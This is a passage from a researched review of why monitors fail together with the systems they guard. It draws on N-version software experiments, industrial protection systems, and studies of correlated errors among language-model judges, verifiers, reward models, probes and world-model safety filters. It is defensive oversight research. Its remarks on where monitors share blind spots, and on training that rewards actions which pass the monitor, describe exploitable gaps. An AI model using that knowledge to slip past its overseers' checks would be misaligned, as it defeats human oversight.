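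Counting joint failures also requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this for systems that judge claims. They ask both systems about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A system that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. Suppose two systems judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions show a joint failure rate of at least 6%. In the other four, both systems are consistently wrong, which looks the same as both being right, so the method is weakest for systems that rarely contradict themselves.

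### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why completely isolating teams does not make their programs' failures statistically independent. They imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and measure the difficulty of an input x by θ(x), the share of those programs that fail on it. They treat the programs of two teams that never communicate as two random draws from this collection.

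For any one input, the two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But in use, inputs vary, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all of them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

joint failure rate = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average failure rate of a single program. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that never occur).

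Suppose that 1% of inputs defeat half of all programs and the rest defeat none:

1. A single program fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs.
2. Independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025%.
3. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, which is 100 times higher.

The error correlation in this example is about 0.5. When one program fails, the input must be difficult, so the other program fails half the time.

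Littlewood describes the same effect in hardware. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing to start, whatever the conditions, both fail in 1% of emergencies. But if 10% of emergencies are so severe that no pump of this type can start, and the pumps always start in the others, the second pump adds no protection.

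The effect can be large even if no input is very difficult. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, only 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, designers would need five of them for a majority vote to be wrong less than once in a billion inputs, but because difficulty varies, they need seventeen.

The theorem is about the average over all pairs of programs that teams might write, so a particular pair may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. Designers can't count on this, but they may find it by testing the pair they have.

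### Deliberately different methods

A monitor usually has a different task from the system it guards, and its designers can choose a different way of building it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover such choices. Each method of development now has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B. The joint failure rate becomes

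p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

For example, suppose a car drives half the time by day and half at night. Programs built with method A fail on 2% of night inputs and never by day, and programs built with method B do the reverse. Each program fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, a program from A and a program from B would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but they never fail together.

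Now suppose that every program of either kind fails on an additional 0.1% of inputs, both by day and by night. The joint failure rate is then 0.1%, about eight times the rate expected under independence, so these shared failures more than cancel the advantage from all the other inputs.

Littlewood and colleagues think a negative correlation is possible, but see no current way to justify assuming one in a real application. They report a positive correlation in data from one experiment with separately written programs, and a negative one in another where researchers had planted the errors. They call the second case rather contrived. Different methods should still help if they produce equally reliable programs, because for given error rates the joint failure rate is highest when the same inputs are hard for both methods.

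### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the assumption. Knight and Leveson wanted to evaluate N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

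Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 such inputs would be expected if they failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

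A second program can be useful even when its failures are not independent of the first's. In the published counts, two programs failed together on average on about 13 of the million inputs, while independence predicts 0.36. But a single program failed on about 700, so a second program would still have been right on about 98% of the inputs the first got wrong.

Individual pairs varied widely around the average. Virginia's program 8 failed on 323 inputs, and California's program 20 failed on all of them. Yet program 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs, and its author had worked on the other side of the country. California's program 24 failed on 260 inputs, and no Virginia program failed on any of them.

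Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a line, several programmers tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, but the first program failed whenever the second did.

But a shared mistake may cause few joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. A team that looks for common faults in the code can therefore misjudge how often two systems fail together.

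The researchers limited their conclusion to this problem. The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. But experience did not clearly prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

### The critics and the reply

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, on a small problem and with too little testing. In UCLA's own six-program experiment, developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those was identical.

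In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published failure rates or tested for statistical independence. Knight and Leveson's programs were at least as reliable as those in the other experiments that reported failure rates, so poor quality was unlikely to explain their shared failures.

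They add that UCLA's stricter process may have reduced diversity. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, and the programs had to produce the same intermediate results so that the system could compare them. A detailed specification prevents misunderstandings, but it also leads every team to the same solution, including any error in it.

Joseph raised a separate objection, that a majority vote gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs give the *same* wrong answer. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no answer when it needs one has also failed. The objection is weaker for a monitor that only passes or refuses actions, because if the guarded system proposes something dangerous and the monitor passes it, the action goes ahead whether or not the two made the same mistake.

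The best evidence in the dispute is a later study led by NASA, in which Kelly was one of the researchers and four universities produced 20 programs. It also found that the programs did not fail independently. Because four universities took part, it is hard to attribute the result to one class of students. However, students wrote the programs in all of these experiments, and the size of the effect in industrial software remains uncertain.

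For decades, the cost of writing each program several times limited work on N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs so cheap to write.

### How industry separates control from protection

In safety-critical plants, a control system runs the process and a protection system acts only when the plant enters a dangerous state. Littlewood and colleagues describe a typical protection system with two channels, each with its own sensors, computer and actuators. The channels do not communicate, and either can shut down the plant whatever the other does. Engineers may also have the channels measure different physical quantities, which is called functional diversity. This helps against a sensor fault or a condition that affects only one kind of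 measurement, but the programs that process the measurements may still have difficulties in common.

Other industries compare two programs and treat disagreement as a reason to stop. According to Knight and Leveson, Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if their results differed. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected when two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, because the crew could fly safely without them. Both systems need a safe fallback, and neither reacts when both programs make the same error.

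Standards give little automatic credit for building systems separately. Littlewood and colleagues report that the 1992 guidelines for civil aviation software did not require separately written programs. A company could offer them in place of some standard assurance work, but it had to demonstrate the benefit it claimed. Defence standards took a similar position. Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but their certification did not rely on it.

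Engineers often account for common causes with a *β-factor*, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. Littlewood cites hardware data that put it between 0.07 and 0.4. For two channels with the same low failure rate p, β plays nearly the same role as ρ, because the joint failure rate is about ρ × p. With those values, a second channel would still work in at most 60% to 93% of the cases where the first fails.

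This allowance means designers have to build more reliable channels. Suppose a system has three channels, needs two of them to work, and may fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the channels fail independently, each may fail on up to 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes of failure, the limit is about 0.5%.

Littlewood questions whether it is safe to keep β fixed. Better testing may remove faults that affect one channel more readily than faults that affect all of them. The share of failures with a common cause would then rise as the channels improve, and an engineer who kept the old β would underestimate the joint failure rate.

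### When is the more independent monitor worse?

Building a monitor differently may also make it less accurate, because it may have to use a poorer sensor, a smaller data set or a method that suits the task less well. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B is different enough from method A but much less reliable, a system with one program from each may fail more often than one with two programs from A. But two inferior methods may make a better pair than the two best ones if their errors overlap less.

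Dividing the joint failure rate by p₁ gives the share of the guarded system's errors that the monitor misses:

missed share = p₂ + ρ√(p₂(1 − p₂)) × √((1 − p₁)/p₁).

If the guarded system errs in 10% of cases, the last factor is 3. The table compares an accurate but correlated monitor with several alternatives.

| Monitor's error rate | Error correlation | Missed share | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
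| 5% | 0.25 | 21% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 15% | 0.10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 0 | 25% | 2.5% |

A statistically independent monitor misses the guarded system's errors at the same rate as any other danger. It therefore catches more of these errors than the correlated monitor if its overall error rate is below the share that the correlated monitor misses, here about 21%. This holds even though the independent monitor may err up to four times as often overall. If the more diverse monitor's errors still have a correlation of 0.10 with the guarded system's, the break-even error rate falls to about 12%.

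The break-even point also depends on how often the guarded system errs. If it errs in only 1% of cases and the first monitor keeps its 5% error rate and correlation of 0.25, that monitor misses 59% of the system's errors. An independent monitor that misses half of all dangers would let fewer through. So as the guarded system improves, a given correlation makes the monitor miss a larger share of the remaining errors, although the correlation may itself change.

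Monitors should be judged on false alarms as well as misses. A monitor that decides by coin toss is independent of the guarded system and stops half of that system's errors, but it also blocks half of all safe actions. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the false-alarm rate equal or assign a weight to each kind of error.

Knight and Leveson's counts include a real example of both outcomes. Suppose California's programs 20 and 22 each served as a check on two of the Virginia programs, and a check misses an error whenever it fails on the same input as the program it checks. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs and failed about ten times as often as program 20.

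| Program to check | Its failures | Missed by number 20 (936 failures overall) | Missed by number 22 (9,656 failures overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 8 | 323 | 323 | 36 |
| Number 6 | 1,149 | 3 | 15 |

The less reliable check is far better for program 8, while the more reliable one is far better for program 6. These pairs stand out in the published counts, so they are not typical, but they show that nobody can rank two monitors without knowing which system they will guard.

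A more cautious monitor can partly make up for having errors that are correlated with the guarded system's. In the first example, the guarded system errs in 10% of cases, and an independent monitor with a 5% error rate misses 5% of those errors. A monitor with correlated errors is sure to do as well if its own error rate is at most 0.5%, because even if it errs only where the guarded system does, it misses at most 5% of the system's errors. Designers may be able to reach that rate by making the monitor refuse more doubtful actions, though it will then raise more false alarms. This works only where the monitor can detect some sign of danger. If both systems rely on a sensor that reports an empty road when a pedestrian is there, a stricter threshold will not protect the pedestrian unless the monitor also stops the car from driving on roads that appear empty.

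## Shared training data and shared architecture in language models

A language model can monitor another language model, for example by reading an agent's next command and deciding whether it may run. Language models have much more in common than the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, who shared little beyond a specification. Developers train the models on overlapping collections of web text, mostly with the same basic design (the transformer), and may then tune them on similar examples of good answers. If these similarities make two models err on the same cases, buying the monitor from a different company may add little protection.

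### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards that publish each model's answers. Stanford's Helm had results for 71 models on 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face had results for 349 models on 12,032.

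When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. If they had guessed at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time on Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, and 13% on Hugging Face, where most have nine. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

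This matters most for a checker that works out its own answer and rejects any answer that differs. Suppose a guarded model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the checker is also wrong on 100 of those. If the wrong answers on Helm matched only by chance, about 33 of the 200 errors would pass. At a match rate of 60%, 60 would pass. But the match rate alone can't give the joint failure rate, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong on the same question.

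Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to the match rate when the others stay the same. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face.

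A buyer can't always see what two models have in common. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects them. A company that used one to check the other would in effect have had no independent check.

Some answers that models share are marked wrong only because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and also found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than chance. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models agreed on one "wrong" answer. In six of these, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but they suggest that near-unanimous agreement is poor evidence of a shared mistake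 until somebody has checked the answer key.

### A measure of similarity that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure that subtracts this kind of agreement. They call it CAPA, and the calculation has three steps:

1. *Observed agreement.* For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. The average over all questions is the probability that the models agree if each draws its answer from its own probabilities.
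2. *Chance agreement.* Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and let each question have m options. Two unrelated models with these averages would agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).
3. *CAPA* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models agree 75% of the time on questions with four options. If each gives the right answer a probability of 80%, chance agreement is 65% and CAPA is 0.28. If each gives it only 50%, chance agreement is 33% and CAPA is 0.63, because accuracy explains less of the agreement.

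Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. On both tests, similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' regression. If the trend continues, guarded models and monitors will make fewer errors as they improve, but they may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

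### When one model grades another

Goel and colleagues also tested a task closer to monitoring. Nine judge models read free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions from up to 39 other models and accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the official one. Judges accepted more answers from models that were similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and acceptance. Part of this correlation arose because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

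In one of their examples, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model was right on 41% of questions and the Llama model on 51%. If their free-text answers were no more accurate than that, the judge accepted at least 50% of the Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 32% of the Llama model's.

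Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The key overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied it, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because wherever the key was wrong, it marked their right answers as wrong. In a monitor, the first kind of error would be a miss and the second a false alarm.

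*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how models verified solutions written by themselves, by models in the same family (24 pairs), and by models in different families (108 pairs). Verifiers tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from their own family. They also accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions were generally more similar to their own, even across families. Strong reasoning models gained the most from a verifier in another family.

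### Why a different family helped so little

These results suggest choosing a monitor from another model family, and Gorbett and colleagues measured how much that helps. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five data sets. For each model, a probe (a small classifier) used the model's internal activations to judge whether each claim was true. For each pair of models, they then calculated the share of false claims that both probes accepted as true.

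The study used two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between a model's average activations for true and for false claims, and a logistic probe is a classifier fitted to the same activations. Pairing mass-mean probes from different model families, rather than the same family, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share that both accepted was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, a difference that chance could explain.

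The formula for joint failures shows why. Joint acceptance is the product of the two error rates plus a term for the correlation, and a different family reduces only the second part. The comparison also had a flaw, because two of the five families contained a single model each. Those two models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without them:

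| Probe | Pair | Product of error rates | Correlation term | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

About half of the joint acceptance comes from the error rates alone, and no choice of model family can remove that half. Even the one-point gain with mass-mean probes disappeared when the comparison included only models of similar size.

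As with the more independent monitors compared earlier, a loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. Suppose two probes each accept 21% of false claims and have a correlation of 0.36. Replacing one of them with a probe that lowers the correlation to 0.26 no longer helps if the new probe accepts 27% of false claims.

Accuracy also explains why pairs of probes did better than pairs of models that answered in text. When both methods called the same share of claims true, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims when answering in text, and both mass-mean probes accepted 9.1%. The product of the individual error rates was 9.3% for the text answers and 5.4% for the probes, while the correlation term was nearly the same.

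However, the result depends on how often these models err. If each erred 1% of the time, independent errors would coincide only 0.01% of the time, so nearly all joint failures would come from the correlation. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then prevent about 27% of them. Using a model from a different family could therefore matter much more for accurate systems than it did in this experiment, if it lowers their correlation by as much.

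Joint acceptance varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between family averages. A designer would therefore learn more by testing the intended pair than by asking who made the models.

### More judges, few extra votes

Designers could also add more monitors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

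To find out how many independent judges the nine were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of k judges have the same variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The average for n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

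The majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had voted independently. Asking them to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

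This count of effective votes applies when the judges' verdicts are averaged or decided by majority, but a safety monitor could instead refuse whenever the judges disagree. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Requiring unanimity would have stopped 251 of the majority's 280 errors and let 29 through, but it would also have refused 430 of the majority's 720 correct verdicts. So a conservative rule can give more protection than a majority vote when judges are correlated, but it also raises many false alarms.

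*SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check labels for products sold online, reports a similar count. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although this panel did beat every individual judge.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares error correlations within and across families in four studies:

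| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Using a model from a different family lowers the correlation in every row, but most of it remains. Some pairs are exceptions to these averages. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.9 votes.

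Chen's main point is that correlations between pairs can't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all dangers, and the dangers fall into four equally common kinds. In one case, every monitor catches the first kind, and a different pair of monitors misses each of the other three. In another case, all three monitors miss the first kind, and a different single monitor misses each of the other three. The correlation between any two monitors' misses is zero in both cases, but the three never fail together in the first case, while in the second they all miss a quarter of the dangers.

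All 67 of Chen's models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation between the models predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Voting among these models cannot produce the right answer to a problem that all of them got wrong.

### Reward models with the same pretraining

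Developers train language models partly with reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. Unlike a monitor, a reward model doesn't block answers, but training pushes the language model towards whatever scores well, including bad answers that the reward model overrates.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether combining several reward models could offset their individual errors. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data. They combined these in groups of five, taken either from the same pretraining run or from five different ones.

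In one test, reward models picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ordinary ones. The larger model scored the selected summary higher in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when a group from one pretraining run had chosen it, and 90% when a group from five runs had chosen it.

Even the more varied groups failed when all their members made the same mistake. After the language model was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy made them short and removed many of the numbers.

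Eisenstein and colleagues also tried more conservative ways to combine the scores, such as using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed. These did slightly better than the average in some tests with small models, but usually did no better. A penalty for disagreement has no effect where all five agree on a mistake, so this kind of caution could not replace independence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as a group of reward models grows, averaging removes their independent errors but keeps any bias they share.

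### What could make the errors alike?

The evidence is clearest for shared pretraining, because Eisenstein and colleagues varied it while keeping the design and the preference data fixed. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more with one another than with models from other runs, so something in the run must cause part of the shared error. All five runs drew their text from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how much agreement would remain with different text. None of the other studies trained otherwise identical models on different text either.

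The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. Many of the Hugging Face models in Kim and colleagues' regression are adaptations of another developer's model, so two models with the same architecture may also share pretrained weights. Goel and colleagues made a more direct comparison with Falcon3, which exists both as a transformer and in a version built on Mamba, a different architecture. They compared the two versions with each other and with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. The table gives CAPA before and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests:

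| Pair | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. But the Mamba version of Falcon was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the transformer version was, which could also mean that architecture has an effect. One Mamba model is too little evidence to tell, especially as the two Falcon versions may also differ in their training.

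Every pair in the table became more similar after instruction tuning. Among the 130 models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy in the tuned ones. Goel and colleagues suspect this is because developers use similar instruction data, but they did not vary the data to test this. Tuning does not always make models more similar, since the tuned Llama-3-70B was the most unusual of Bradley's 37 models and its untuned version was not unusual at all.

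Hard questions could produce correlated errors even in models with no shared training, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. Kohli tested this by grouping items by how much human annotators disagreed on them, then shuffling each judge's errors within the groups. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the correlation. Goel and colleagues measured difficulty by how many models got a question wrong, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

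A question that is easy for people may be hard for nearly all language models. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, the difficulty of an input is the share of all possible programs that fail on it. For language models, difficulty defined this way is partly a result of their shared training, so an experiment can't treat difficulty and shared training as rival explanations for the failures that models have in common.

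None of the studies tests whether models become alike by training on one another's outputs. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this, but a company can also train on text from another company's model. Such training could explain the near-identical errors of the Google and Writer models, but so could a shared base model, and their answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

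### A monitor has a different job

Most of these experiments give two models the same question. A monitor sees an action that the guarded model has already proposed and must decide whether it is dangerous. This may be easier than choosing the action, just as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. If so, the shared errors in these experiments would overstate the problem. But the monitor may also read the guarded model's reasons, and a plausible but wrong argument could mislead both. In the verification experiments, similar models did accept one another's wrong solutions, but these were solutions to test problems, not proposals for dangerous actions.

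Gorbett and colleagues tested models on fixed claims, and they point out that errors may be more correlated on text the guarded model wrote itself. Training can make this worse if it rewards actions that pass the monitor. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the reward models shared a bias toward lists. This bias would have looked harmless in the original data, where lists were rare, and it became important only after training made lists common.

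Kohli's judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, whereas a deployed monitor may have to catch errors that occur once in 1,000 actions. If both systems err at that rate and the correlation stays at 0.3, the monitor misses about 30% of the guarded system's errors, compared with about 3% if the correlation falls to 0.03. These studies don't show which correlation is more realistic, so designers have to test the monitor on dangerous actions that the guarded system has proposed.

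They can also look for shared errors among the cases that both systems accept. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. In the least confident tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A classifier they trained to find shared errors did better than this ranking with one kind of probe and worse with the other. When they trained it on other data sets, it did worse with both.

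## Monitors that read, or help to train, the system they guard

The main objection to keeping a monitor separate from the system it guards is that the monitor then has less information. A language model or a robot's planner computes far more than it puts into its final answer or command, and a monitor that reads those intermediate results might find signs of danger that never reach the output. Reading them also takes little extra computation, because the guarded system has already produced them.

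A monitor that reads the guarded system's intermediate results can work only if those results contain the information it needs. The guarded system learns to do its own task and may discard information that matters only for safety.

### How a world model can lose an obstacle

Robots that plan from camera images often use a world model, like the ones that misled some of the filters in Cao and Bansal's tests. Predicting every pixel of the next image would be slow, so many world models compress the images first. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe a common design. An encoder turns recent images into a code, a short list of numbers also called a latent. A dynamics model predicts the next code from the current one and a proposed action. During training, a decoder learns to rebuild the images from the codes, which pushes the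 encoder to keep what the images show.

Some world models have no decoder. The one that Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* learns to predict its own next code and to infer the robot's action from the codes before and after it. Its code has 192 numbers, while a single 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288. An obstacle that never moves probably contributes little to either training task, so the encoder can leave it out of the code.

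Suppose a ball rolls towards a block in one scene and towards open floor in another, and the encoder gives both scenes the same code. A monitor that receives only the code and the proposed push must give the same verdict for the same push in both scenes. If the push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other, the verdict is wrong for one of them. More training of the monitor can't fix this, and a stricter threshold would only replace the missed collision with a false alarm. A second encoder that reads the same images could detect the block, but only if the images show it.

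### Counting the false alarms a code forces

Mootz and colleagues measure this problem with recorded data. Two recorded moments almost never have exactly the same code, so the researchers group similar codes and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

For example, suppose 100 safe actions fall into four cells. Cell A has 40 safe actions and no dangerous ones, cell B has 30 safe and one dangerous, cell C has 20 safe and nine dangerous, and cell D has 10 safe and none dangerous. Only B and C contain both kinds, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50%.

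A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no recorded dangerous action must refuse at least 50 safe actions. It has to refuse every cell that contains a recorded dangerous action, here B and C, and those two cells also contain 50 safe actions. A filter that refuses only B and C achieves this minimum.

The overlap depends heavily on cell size. It is 100% for any code when a single cell contains every action, and zero when each action has its own cell. The overlap is useful for comparing codes at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how many false alarms a real filter will raise, because a trained classifier can distinguish between actions in the same cell.

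### Three places to use the safety labels

In the experiment, a planner pushed a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. A block stood in a random place in each episode. The filter checked every proposed action, which lasted five simulator steps, and braked the ball if it rejected the action. An action counted as dangerous if the ball touched a wall or the block during those steps or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes, in which about one action in six was dangerous.

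Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- *A classifier on the planner's code.* The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to recognise danger from its code.
- *A jointly trained code.* The world model learns to predict both the next code and the safety labels, so one code has to serve both purposes.
- *A separate safety encoder.* The planner's world model stays as it was, and a second, smaller network turns the same inputs into a code of 20 numbers, trained only for safety.

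Conformal calibration set each filter's threshold so that it should accept a dangerous action at most 2% of the time. The actual rates were 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.1%, so the filters missed dangerous actions about equally often. The planner was the same throughout.

| | Planner's code | Jointly trained code | Separate safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
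| Dangers from the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. So the filter with the separate encoder prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. The other two filters rejected actions so often that the ball stopped in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

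To test whether each code represented the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood. The action was safe in one scene of each pair and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's code gave the same verdict for both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The filter on the separate code was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs, compared with 10% for the filter on the jointly trained code.

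The filter on the planner's code still met its 2% limit on misses, because most dangers came from the walls and it could recognise those. Most of its misses involved the block, where it missed about one danger in seven. So an overall miss rate can look acceptable even if the monitor has no information about one kind of danger.

### Is it the separation that helps?

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the encoders apart. The planner's encoder is a transformer and the safety encoder is a convolutional network, an older design for images, so the type of network changed along with the training. The jointly trained model also gave the safety labels one fixed weight. A higher weight might have kept the block in the code, though it might also have made planning worse.

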